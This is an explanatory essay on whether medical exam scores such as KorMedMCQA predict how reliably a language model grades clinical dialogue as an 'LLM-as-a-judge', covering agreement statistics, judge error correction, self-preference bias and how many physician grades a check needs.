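# Medical exam scores as a guide to choosing AI judges of clinical dialogue

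## Judge models, medical exam benchmarks and what makes a grader reliable

A medical chatbot is a language model (a program that generates text) that talks with patients or clinicians. Physicians can grade the quality of its conversations, but their time is scarce and expensive, and one comparison of chatbots can produce thousands of conversations. Many researchers therefore prompt a second language model to do the grading. They call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the grading model is the judge model, or judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies that used one. Of these, 7 appeared in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

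Dozens of models could serve as a judge, and one shortcut for choosing among them is the exam score, the share of multiple-choice medical questions that a model answers correctly. Looking up a published score is quick, while testing a judge against physicians takes up the time that the judge is supposed to save. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), a Korean team, chose the judge in *Format Inertia* largely for its results on a licensing-exam benchmark called KorMedMCQA. But picking the right option out of five is a different task from grading somebody else's conversation with a patient, so a model could do well on exams and still grade badly.

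### What a judge model receives and returns

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judging as a function that takes the text to grade, the criteria and, optionally, a reference answer, and returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation. In clinical dialogue, the text is a conversation of several turns between a real or simulated patient and a clinician or chatbot. The criteria usually form a rubric, a written list against which the judge checks the response. A reference answer is a correct answer that the judge is given to use while grading.

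Lim and colleagues use a very simple judge to assess a chatbot that interviews patients before a medical consultation and offers a few answer options with each question. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the conversation so far, the chatbot's next question with its options, and a single criterion, which is whether the question effectively draws out new information needed for the diagnosis. It returns a short explanation and then True or False. The prompt contains no reference answer, and it is hard to see what one would be, since a good interviewer could ask several different questions next.

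Other designs give the judge more to do. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) has a rubric for each case, and the judge marks every criterion Satisfied or Not Satisfied. Each criterion has a weight, which can be negative. The case score is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A consultation that earns 12 of 20 possible points and loses 2 on a negative criterion would score 0.5. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had each judge read eight consultations on the same case at once, score the physician's turns from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then rank all eight.

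Some judges have a much narrower job. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a judge marks a model's free-text diagnosis correct or incorrect, because different wordings can name the same disease. The judge can use a reference answer because each case has a true diagnosis. This is closer to marking an exam than to assessing a conversation, so results about one kind of grading may not hold for the other.

### KorMedMCQA, and an exam question beside an interview turn

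*KorMedMCQA* (Kweon, Choi and colleagues, 2024) collects 7,469 multiple-choice questions from official releases of Korean licensing exams: 2,489 for doctors (2012 to 2024), 1,751 for nurses and 1,817 for pharmacists (both 2019 to 2024), and 1,412 for dentists (2020 to 2024). Each question has five options and one correct answer. The team dropped about 100 questions that had several correct answers and nearly 1,000 that depended on an image or video. Scoring takes no judgment, because a short script finds the chosen letter in the model's output and compares it with the answer key.

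The mix of questions affects how well the score measures clinical skill. Models are tested only on the 3,009 questions from the 2022 to 2024 exams, and 435 of these are from the doctors' exam. The overall average counts every question equally, so about 86% of it reflects nursing, pharmacy and dentistry. The exams also cover Korean health law. Four licensed professionals reviewed 200 questions that at least two of three strong models had got wrong. They attributed 34% of the errors to gaps in knowledge of regulations and 36% to gaps in clinical knowledge.

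One of the doctors' questions describes a 13-month-old boy who comes to the hospital because his older brother was diagnosed with measles the day before. The boy is well, and his record lists five vaccines, none of them against measles. The candidate must choose between observing him and giving him vitamin A, a monoclonal antibody, immunoglobulin or the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. The correct answer is the vaccine because, according to the worked solution, a child who hasn't had it should get it within 72 hours of exposure. The question includes all the information a candidate needs except the medical knowledge.

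Lim and colleagues give examples of turns that a judge has to grade. In one, a patient with a headache has already described by the tenth turn where it hurts, when it began, what the pain is like and what other symptoms came with it. The chatbot then asks when the symptoms started, with four options that run from today to more than a week ago. The turn fails because the chatbot had asked the same thing in slightly different words in turn four, although the question itself is fine and a doctor might well ask it. In the matching good example, the chatbot asks at turn five whether anything such as stress, lack of sleep or a change of diet came before the headache. That turn passes because nobody had raised the subject yet.

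A judge needs hardly any medical knowledge to tell the good turn from the bad one, but it has to keep track of what the patient has already said. Other turns would require far more medical knowledge to judge, such as one in which the chatbot moves on without asking about a warning sign. Neither kind of turn has an official answer key, so physicians have to set the standard.

### Reliability as agreement with clinicians

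A judge of clinical dialogue needs to be reliable in the sense of agreeing with qualified clinicians. Li and colleagues also assess judges by how well their grades align with human ones. In measurement theory, as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, reliability has an older meaning, which is that the same procedure gives the same result when repeated. Whether the procedure measures the right thing is a separate question, called validity. Calling a judge "reliable" may therefore mean only that it gives the same grade when it assesses the same dialogue twice.

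A judge model can score very consistently and still be mostly wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judge models score 300 answers to general, non-medical questions three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters (1 would be a perfect linear relation, 0 none) and were on average 23 points too high. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical scores for 92.3% of the answers and had a slightly higher correlation with the human average, 0.340. Disagreement among the humans cannot explain these low correlations, since their ratings correlated 0.967 with one another. Larger judges may well do better than these two.

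Agreement between several judge models is no safer a sign of reliability. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models that rated how comprehensive legal texts were agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, yet each correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human consensus. The humans' agreement was close to chance, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Still, the models had clearly converged on something other than the human view.

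How to measure agreement depends on what the judge returns. For scores, researchers mostly report a correlation, which has a blind spot: a judge that gives every consultation one point too many can correlate perfectly with the physicians. For pass-or-fail grades the simplest figure is the share of items on which judge and physician agree, and this flatters the judge whenever most items deserve the same grade. Jacob Cohen's objection, which McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, was that raters who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. The statistic known as Cohen's kappa takes that chance agreement out:

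κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose a judge and a physician each grade the same 100 turns of patient interviews:

| | Physician passes | Physician fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
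| Judge passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the physician agree on 85 of the 100 turns (80 passes and 5 fails), so Pₒ is 0.85. The judge passes 90% of turns and the physician 85%, so by chance both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of turns and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Pₑ is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. This means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

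The 85% agreement looks even worse when compared with a judge that passes every turn without reading it, which would also agree with the physician on 85 turns but have a kappa of 0. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In the table, the judge passed 10 of the 15 turns that the physician failed, and failed 5 that the physician passed. If those two kinds of disagreement were swapped, kappa would still be 0.32, but the judge would be too strict instead of too lenient. These are very different faults in judging a medical chatbot, so a study that reports only kappa leaves out information that readers need.

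In practice, percent agreement can look much stronger than kappa. Li and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, agreed with human raters 80% of the time, but kappa was 0.59. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme example. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes". When the 53 agreements are split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa is 0.77.

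That sensitivity can also make good raters look unreliable. If nearly every turn in a sample is good, two expert raters will pass nearly all of them, and their kappa can be low even though both are right. This is one of the main criticisms of kappa in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, and the natural one is the physician agreement level, which is how well physicians agree with one another on the same items. A judge with a kappa of 0.4 does respectably if two physicians also reach 0.4, and poorly if they reach 0.8. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies this idea to judges that grade the accuracy of answers. Its human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and a judge counts as human-like if its own kappa is within one standard deviation of that.

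A judge's measured agreement with clinicians can depend as much on which clinicians it is compared with as on which statistic is used. In one study that Li and colleagues review, a judge agreed with at least one of the experts 83% of the time, but with the majority of them only 51% of the time. *MedRoundsQA* describes a careful comparison, in which three resident physicians independently labelled 300 dialogues and their majority vote became the standard. The researchers tuned the judge's prompt on 100 of the dialogues, froze it, and then measured agreement on the other 200. *AI Consilium* (2026) adds that a judge needs to be checked against physicians on each criterion separately, because it may agree with them on some and not on others.

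### Three questions about exam scores

Whether exam scores predict reliable grading is really three questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

To test whether higher-scoring models grade better on average, researchers would take many models, weak and strong, and compare each one's exam score with its agreement with clinicians. The models that Kweon and colleagues tested scored from 29% (Gemma 2 2B) to 93% (o1-preview). Some relation would be unsurprising across a range that wide, if only because a model that reads Korean poorly will struggle with both exam questions and patient interviews.

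Comparing a single model's grading of items it answers correctly itself with its grading of items it gets wrong tests whether a judge grades better when it knows the answer. Worse grading on the items it gets wrong would suggest that knowledge itself helps with grading. That finding would apply most directly to tasks like marking a diagnosis, and less clearly to the repeated headache question, where there is no medical answer for the judge to know.

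A researcher who picks a judge today mostly has to choose among models that all score high on medical exams, and the scores may help little with that choice. Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *KorMedMCQA-V*, gave newer models the text-only questions from the 2022 and 2023 doctors' exams. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.5% on the 2022 exam and 99.3% on the 2023 exam, and GPT-5 scored 95.6% and 98.0%. On the 150 questions of 2023, that is a difference of two questions, which could easily be luck. Kweon and colleagues had also warned that once their questions were public, later models might be trained on them. Even if exam scores track grading closely from the weakest models to the strongest, the relation can nearly vanish within a range this narrow, an effect that statisticians call range restriction.

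## How medical studies choose their judge model

The easiest way to pick a judge is to look up exam scores. In an October 2025 study, Lim and colleagues relied mainly on this method, then ran a small check against physicians. Other teams have asked people which of several judges grades best, or measured how much each candidate's grades differ from human ones. The choice of method strongly affects what a reader can conclude about the judge.

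### The Korean pre-consultation study

Lim and colleagues studied chatbots that repeat questions in long patient interviews, a fault they also saw in VDoc, a South Korean service that interviews patients before they see a doctor. In one 15-turn interview, the chatbot kept asking after turn eight where the pain was and when the symptoms began, although the patient had already answered both questions fully. The team suspected the training data, about 8,000 interviews that forty doctors had produced with a simulated patient. Some 5,500 of these lasted only four to six turns, and 111 reached twelve. A chatbot trained on them has few long interviews to learn from and may fall back on familiar question patterns, which Lim and colleagues call "format inertia".

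To test the idea, they fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen2.5 3B, on three sets of interviews. One had 1,000 interviews with the usual mix of lengths, another had all 8,000, and a balanced set had 111 interviews of each length from four to twelve turns. Each version then interviewed 100 simulated patients, played by OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, marked every question true or false on whether it elicited new information needed for diagnosis. These are the shares of turns that passed:

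| Chatbot | No fine-tuning | 1,000 usual interviews | 8,000 usual interviews | About 1,000 balanced interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.783 | 0.746 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | – | – | – |

Fine-tuning on the usual mix made both models worse, and using eight times as much of it made them slightly worse still. Fine-tuning on the balanced set improved both over their original versions. Larger Gemma-3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, show the same pattern.

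Lim and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for its "strong performance on Korean medical QA benchmarks", above all KorMedMCQA, which they describe as "a key reference for evaluating its judgment capabilities". They therefore use the exam score as a direct proxy for grading skill. The paper they cite for the benchmark, by Kweon and colleagues, has no score for this model. It covers models from 2024 and earlier, and the version of GPT-4.1-mini used as the judge dates from 14 April 2025. Lim and colleagues give no score either, so readers cannot tell how well the model performed.

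The closest model to GPT-4.1-mini in the benchmark paper is GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 70.3%, below the human examinees' 77.1%. It scored 83% on the nurses' exam but only 63% on the doctors' exam. GPT-4.1-mini is newer and may well do much better, so its performance can't be inferred from these scores. But they show why a claim of "strong performance on KorMedMCQA" needs a number, preferably for the doctors' questions.

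In addition to the exam score, Lim and colleagues used grades from two medical experts, who independently graded 240 samples from the evaluation by the judge's own criterion. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.8091 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.8129. The correlation compares the human grades with the judge's, but it is unclear what the kappa compares. Lim and colleagues introduce it as "inter-rater agreement" right after mentioning the two experts, so it could measure the experts' agreement with each other or with the judge. If it measures only their agreement with each other, it contains no information about the judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

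When two raters give only true-or-false grades, kappa and Spearman's correlation are nearly equal if both raters pass about the same share of items, and otherwise kappa is lower. Values of 0.8091 and 0.8129 would therefore be expected if both came from the same comparison between physicians and the judge, though they could also be close by coincidence. The study's limitations section still proposes, as future work, a systematic analysis of how the judge's assessments correlate with those of human experts, which suggests that the 240 samples did not settle the question.

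GPT-4.1-mini was both the judge and one of the models tested. It passed 88.0% of its own questions and finished just behind the best version of Gemma-3 4B. Judges can rate their own output higher than other raters do, a bias known as self-preference. If that happened here, Gemma's real lead is larger than the table shows. The bias matters less for the study's main comparison, which is between versions of the same small model, all fine-tuned on interviews that doctors had conducted.

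### What judge error does to the pass rates

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and these change the pass rates in a predictable way. Suppose physicians would pass a share p of a chatbot's turns. The judge passes a share Se of those good turns (its sensitivity) and fails a share Sp of the bad ones (its specificity). Its observed pass rate then has two parts, the good turns it rightly passes and the bad turns it lets through:

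observed pass rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

If Se and Sp are the same for two chatbots, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

observed gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gap

The judge therefore shrinks the measured differences between chatbots. This example assumes that Se is 0.95 and Sp is 0.85. These values are plausible because a judge with these error rates would have a kappa of about 0.78 against physicians on turns like those in the Korean study. The measured gap between the best and worst versions of Gemma-3 4B is 0.891 − 0.811 = 0.080. Dividing by 0.95 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.80 gives a true gap of 0.10, so the judge's scores would understate the benefit of balanced training data by a fifth.

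Solving the formula for p recovers the true rates as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends exactly this correction, which goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

p = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the two Gemma versions, this gives about 0.93 and 0.83. The correction requires Se and Sp, which a team can't get from an exam score and can learn only by having people grade some of the same turns.

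Judge errors can change the ranking of chatbots if they affect some more than others, while errors that affect all of them equally only shrink the gaps. For example, two chatbots might both have a true pass rate of 0.85, but Sp might be 0.10 lower for one of them, perhaps because its bad questions sound more professional. The judge would then pass an extra tenth of that chatbot's bad turns, which make up 15% of its total, and raise its observed pass rate by 0.015. That is more than the 0.011 separating GPT-4.1-mini from the best Gemma-3 4B. If the true pass rate were 0.92, the increase would be only 0.008, too small to reverse the order. Determining which case applies requires physicians' grades for each chatbot separately.

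Unequal treatment of good questions would matter even more, because there are more of them. If 85% of each chatbot's questions were good, and the judge passed 95% of one chatbot's good questions and 97% of the other's, the second chatbot would gain 0.017. A mild preference for one style of wording could produce a difference of that size.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The study doesn't report the number of turns behind each pass rate, but if 100 interviews yielded about 1,000 turns per chatbot, the difference between two chatbots' pass rates would have a margin of error of almost ±0.03, even with a perfect judge. The order of GPT-4.1-mini and the best Gemma-3 4B on this criterion is therefore very uncertain. Gemma's advantage in following the service's format rules, 0.967 against 0.906, is much more certain because a script checks those rules instead of a judge.

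The main finding holds up better. If both versions had a true pass rate of 0.85, leniency alone could produce the whole gap of 0.080 only if the judge let through about 53 percentage points more of one version's bad turns than of the other's, for instance 68% instead of 15%. Lim and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. They measured how closely each new question resembled the most similar earlier one, in wording and in meaning. The resemblance grew during an interview for the versions trained on the usual mix, but not for the original models.

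The check on 240 samples is too small to rule out errors that differ between entries. The nine entries in the table above fail about 18% of their turns on average, so a random sample of 240 would include about 44 bad turns, which gives an Sp of 0.85 a margin of error of roughly ±0.10. If the sample were split evenly among the entries, each would have about five bad turns, too few to show whether the judge is more lenient with any of them.

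### Asking people to compare the judges

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, chose their judges by having people compare the candidates' gradings, without using an exam score. Their suite of 30 medical benchmarks includes open-ended tasks that need a judge, and they considered ten small and medium-sized models, including GPT-4.1 mini. Every candidate first graded the same set of answers from a local model. Volunteers then used a web application built by the team to compare two judges' gradings of the same answer, without knowing which model had produced which. To make the best use of the volunteers' time, the team focused the comparisons on the questions where the judges disagreed most. When two judges did about equally well, the team chose the cheaper one.

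GPT-5 mini performed best overall and became the main judge. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge in the Korean study, was not selected for any task. It may still be a good judge of Korean interviews, since most of the comparisons involved English answers to medical questions, but a team choosing among these ten models in early 2026 had better options.

The comparisons also showed preferences that would have been hard to predict from a general measure of medical knowledge. On one dataset, people clearly preferred GPT-5 nano, which is smaller and cheaper than GPT-5 mini. (Warner and colleagues call the dataset MedCaseReasoning in their main text and MedExQA in an appendix.) The team considered Gemini 3 Flash an excellent judge in general but "far too lenient" when it had to return a numerical score, a difference that its medical knowledge does not explain. They used Grok 4.1 Fast for numerical ratings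 and kept Gemini 3 Flash for other kinds of grading.

A blind comparison shows which judge people prefer, but not how good that judge is. If all ten candidates were too lenient, the winner would just be the least lenient. Focusing on the most disputed questions makes the candidates easier to separate, but it leaves out the mistakes they all share. Warner and colleagues do not report how many comparisons people made or whether those people were clinicians. A layperson can tell whether a grading is coherent and matches the reference answer, but may miss a clinical error that the judge also missed.

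### Measuring each candidate against human ratings

A more informative approach is to have experts grade a set of conversations and then see which candidate model's grades come closest to theirs. Yu, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedKGEval* for simulated consultations in Chinese and English. In some consultations, the chatbot answers questions about a medicine, and the judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 for correctness and comprehensiveness. In the others, the chatbot has to find a diagnosis, and the judge gives 0 to 3 points for the diagnosis and 0 to 2 for how well the chatbot took the patient's history. The judge can use reference facts from a large medical database, so Yu and colleagues looked for a model that follows rules well in both languages rather than one that could work out the right answer alone.

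The researchers shortlisted three models of about the same size, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and calculated each one's mean absolute error, the average distance between its scores and the human scores. QwQ-32B had the lowest error on all four criteria. Its error for history-taking was 0.28 points, against 0.51 for Qwen3-32B and 0.48 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. For the correctness of the diagnosis, the errors were 0.36, 0.63 and 0.64. These differences are large for models of similar size that all perform well in Chinese and English. A team that picked one on general reputation could easily have ended up with nearly twice the error.

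The mean absolute error can make a poor judge look accurate. If experts give 2 points to 90% of replies and 1 point to the rest, a judge that always gives 2 has an error of only 0.1, although it has missed every lower-scoring reply. The measure also treats a point too many and a point too few alike, so it can't reveal leniency. Yu and colleagues don't report with their results how far the experts differed from one another or how many replies they rated, and both figures would have helped. Still, their test measures how each candidate grades the kind of conversation it will have to grade, which is what matters for choosing a judge.

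*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of this kind, shows how much a judge's agreement with experts can vary between sections of an exam. The benchmark follows a former US licensing exam in which medical students examined actors playing patients. Its four sections cover gathering information, choosing physical examinations, closing the consultation (explaining the findings and next steps to the patient) and listing possible diagnoses. Three experts graded GPT-4's performance as the student, and six models, all now obsolete, then graded the same material. The table gives each judge's correlation with the experts' average and, in the last row, the range of correlations between pairs of experts.

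| Judge | Gathering information | Physical examination | Closing | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.75 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Experts with each other | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

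Yao and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it agreed best with the experts overall. It matched them on gathering information but was far below them on closing the consultation. The experts agreed with one another at 0.86 or better, so the task wasn't too vague to grade consistently. They thought GPT-4 did worse on closing because that section, unlike the others, has no single right answer to compare with. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did much better on closing, so using a different judge for each section might have worked better.

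GPT-4o might be a better judge than GPT-4, but the experts appear to have graded only ten cases, which is too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about −0.2 to 0.85, and the one for 0.76 from about 0.25 to 0.94. On closing, GPT-4 is ahead of GPT-4o by 0.47 to 0.37 when measured by Kendall's tau, which looks only at the ranking. Ten cases are still enough to rule out GPT-3.5 as a judge.

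The weak models in this table were also weaker at medical exams, which fits the idea that exam scores separate good judges from bad ones over a wide range, but another result from the same study fits it less well. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose instruction-following version scored just 51% on KorMedMCQA, to imitate GPT-4's grades. Its correlation with the experts then reached 0.93 on both gathering information and physical examination, as good as GPT-4's, but stayed below 0.3 on diagnosis. A little training apparently made up for a lack of medical knowledge where the judge compares a question or an examination with a list of approved ones, but not where it has to weigh one diagnosis against another.

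Even a measure with almost no medical knowledge can do well on the simplest of these tasks. BERTScore, which calculates how similar two texts are, had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts on gathering information, slightly better than GPT-4o, but only 0.03 on diagnosis.

### A test of equal means

Six of the seven people behind the Korean study also worked on *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark called EPAG. They write that multiple-choice questions are "insufficient for assessing real-world clinical conversational abilities", and name KorMedMCQA as an example of such a test. They mean the ability to hold a conversation, but it would be surprising if an exam that is a poor measure of that were a good measure of the ability to grade one.

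EPAG uses 520 patient profiles covering 26 diseases. After a chatbot has interviewed a simulated patient, GPT-4o-mini splits the patient's answers into single facts and matches each fact against a list of what a clinician needs to know to diagnose the disease. Each match earns a point, or two points in the weighted version if clinicians rated the item as highly significant. GPT-4o-mini also plays the patient, makes a diagnosis from the interview and checks whether that diagnosis is correct. It is also one of the eleven chatbots being tested. Seo and colleagues give no reason for choosing it.

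The team checked the scores against those of a clinician, who scored one interview for each of the 26 diseases by the same procedure. An F-test found no significant difference in how widely the two sets of scores varied, and a t-test found no significant difference between their averages. The team concluded that the scores were "statistically similar". Their ethics statement also mentions a "high correlation with human evaluation", but the study does not report a correlation figure.

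Equal averages don't show agreement. If a clinician gives three interviews 2, 4 and 6 points and the judge gives them 6, 4 and 2, both sets of scores have the same average and spread. Neither test would find a difference, even though the judge ranked the interviews in reverse order. A correlation or a kappa would reveal the disagreement, and the team had the data to calculate one.

The t-test is also weak evidence that the averages are equal, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. With 26 interviews scored by each side, an ordinary t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The chatbots' scores differ by much less than the test could reliably detect. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.46 in the unweighted version, ahead of GPT-4o with 4.39 and the human clinicians with 4.35. The judge may be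 right to place itself above the clinicians, since the score rewards covering many items in five turns, but the check doesn't support that ranking.

### What the scoping review shows about common practice

No one knows how many medical studies choose a judge by its exam score. The review by Li and colleagues counts which models served as judges in its 134 studies and with what techniques, but doesn't record why researchers chose those models. Judging by the counts, popularity and convenience seem to play a large part. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 studies (67%), Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27. The most common single judge was GPT-4o, used in 34 studies, followed by GPT-4o-mini in 17. MedGemma-27B, which Google built specifically for medicine, appeared in four. Nearly all studies steered the judge through its prompt, while only ten trained it for the task and 18 combined several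 judges.

Li and colleagues also recorded whether each study had compared its judge with human experts. For those that had, they summarise three statistics:

| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items on which judge and experts agree | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

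Adding up the study counts doesn't give the share of studies that checked their judge, because one study may report several statistics and others use different ones, such as the F1-score. The medians look respectable but probably overstate how well judges perform in general. A team whose judge performed badly has good reason to change the prompt or the model before publishing, and judges that nobody checked don't appear in the table.

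The most useful lesson for choosing a judge is that a single model's results can vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 when grading the quality of medical images, but its scores for counselling responses correlated only 0.48 with the experts'. These are different statistics and shouldn't be compared too closely, though Li and colleagues likewise found lower kappas for GPT-4o on mental health. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Opus 4.6, whose kappa was 0.78 when it validated medical concepts and 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts. A model has only one score on a given exam, so researchers can't use that score to predict that the model will do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

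### How many physician grades a check needs

If exam scores are a poor substitute for checking a judge against physicians, the practical question is how much that check costs, which depends on what the team wants to know.

When bad turns are rare, physicians have to grade many turns to measure how reliably the judge catches the bad ones. Estimating an Sp of around 0.85 to within ±0.10 requires about 50 bad turns identified by physicians, and estimating it to within ±0.05 requires about 200. If 15% of turns are bad, physicians have to grade some 330 or 1,300 randomly chosen turns to find that many. A team can reduce this grading by oversampling turns that the judge failed, as long as it corrects for this in the calculation. The sample still needs plenty of turns that the judge passed, because they include the bad turns the judge missed.

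Estimating a chatbot's true pass rate takes fewer grades, because the judge can do part of the work. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, study the situation in which people grade a small sample and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. They give a formula for the variance of the estimate when the judge's error rates have to come from the same data. In the notation used here it reads

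variance = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

where n is the number of turns that both physicians and the judge have graded, N is the number that only the judge has graded, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of grades. The first bracket is the variance a team would get from the physicians' grades alone. The second shows how much the judge reduces it.

With p at 0.85, Se at 0.95 and Sp at 0.85, ρ² comes to about 0.58. Even if the judge grades an unlimited number of turns, it can therefore save at most 58% of the physicians' work. The saving falls quickly with a worse judge. At a correlation of 0.40, the lowest in the scoping review, it is only 16%. For the better judge, the formula gives roughly these numbers of turns for physicians to grade per chatbot:

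| Margin of error for the true pass rate | Physicians only | Physicians plus a very large number of judge grades |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 200 | 80 |
| ±0.03 | 540 | 230 |
| ±0.02 | 1,220 | 520 |

Comparing two chatbots takes more graded turns, because both estimates are uncertain. Physicians would have to grade about 165 turns from each to estimate the difference to within 0.05, which would be enough to confirm a gap of 0.10 like the one between the two Gemma versions. Narrowing the margin to 0.011, the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and the best Gemma-3 4B, would take about 3,400 turns from each. No team is likely to pay for that, so it would be more sensible to call those two chatbots equal.

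These figures are minimums because the formula treats turns as independent, and turns from the same interview resemble one another. It is therefore better to grade a few turns from many interviews than every turn from a few. Shen and colleagues improved estimates from small samples by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% in their tests, which involved toxic comments and unsafe answers, not medical conversations. The formula also treats the physicians' grades as correct, so at least two physicians should grade the same turns independently to catch mistakes and measure physician agreement.

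For a single chatbot, a sound check might consist of 230 turns, each graded by two physicians. If each physician spends two minutes per turn, the grading takes about 15 hours of physicians' time in total. Testing more candidate judges takes no extra physician time, because all of them, including models released later, can grade the same 230 turns.

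## What an exam score could and could not tell about grading

Many studies could get fifteen hours of physicians' time, but looking up an exam score takes a minute. Exam scores would therefore be useful if they predicted even moderately well how well a model grades.

### Why exam scores might predict good grading

A judge that lacks medical knowledge can't see some errors. Suppose a chatbot told the mother of the 13-month-old whose brother has measles to keep the toddler at home and watch for a rash. The advice sounds sensible, but the toddler should get the vaccine within 72 hours of exposure. The Korean exam tests that fact, and a judge that lacked it would pass the advice. Such a judge could also miss a wrong dose, or a chatbot's failure to ask how suddenly a headache began.

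Many researchers assume that a model which can do a task can also grade it. Chehbouni and colleagues trace an early version of this argument to machine translation, where two researchers reasoned that a model able to translate could probably tell good translations from bad ones. Others think that comparing answers is easier than producing them, so a model might be able to grade work it could not do itself. Chehbouni and colleagues are sceptical of judge models, but they too hold that a model's performance on a task can affect its validity as a judge of that task, so even on their view a low exam score is a warning about using the model as a judge.

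Exam scores also reflect general ability, which a judge needs to follow a rubric and read a long conversation. Kweon and colleagues compared how models rank on KorMedMCQA, a benchmark of Korean medical exam questions, and on other benchmarks. KorMedMCQA's rank correlation was 0.763 with MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, 0.754 with the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 0.769 with IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly. Its ranking was therefore about as close to that of an instruction-following test as to that of another medical exam. This supports using exam scores to choose judges, but it weakens the reason for using a medical exam in particular, since a general benchmark might do just as well.

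Exam scores are easiest to defend as a way to rule models out. Choi and colleagues tested 51 models on KorMedMCQA-V, a companion benchmark of 1,534 Korean exam questions with images such as X-rays. One small Korean-language model scored 26.3%, while choosing option E every time would score 22.4%. That result is enough to reject the model as a judge of Korean consultations without consulting a panel of physicians. Such a filter will sometimes discard a usable judge. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is evidence of this, because it matched GPT-4 on two of the four sections of the examination with actors. Losing one usable judge matters little, though, when dozens of other candidates are available.

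### What the answer options give away

A judge of a patient interview usually has no answer options to choose from. *It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the options help by pairing multiple-choice questions with free-response versions. Without the options, the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, all now superseded, fell by an average of 39 percentage points. Human scores also fell, by 22 points, so much of the models' drop comes from the harder format. The other 17 points suggest that the models relied on the options more than people did.

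The team then hid more and more of each question. GPT-4o still chose the right option 37% of the time when the whole question was hidden, and the three models together did better than chance. Their free-response scores were close to zero, as expected. Models can therefore earn exam marks by guessing from the wording of the options, which doesn't help them grade an interview.

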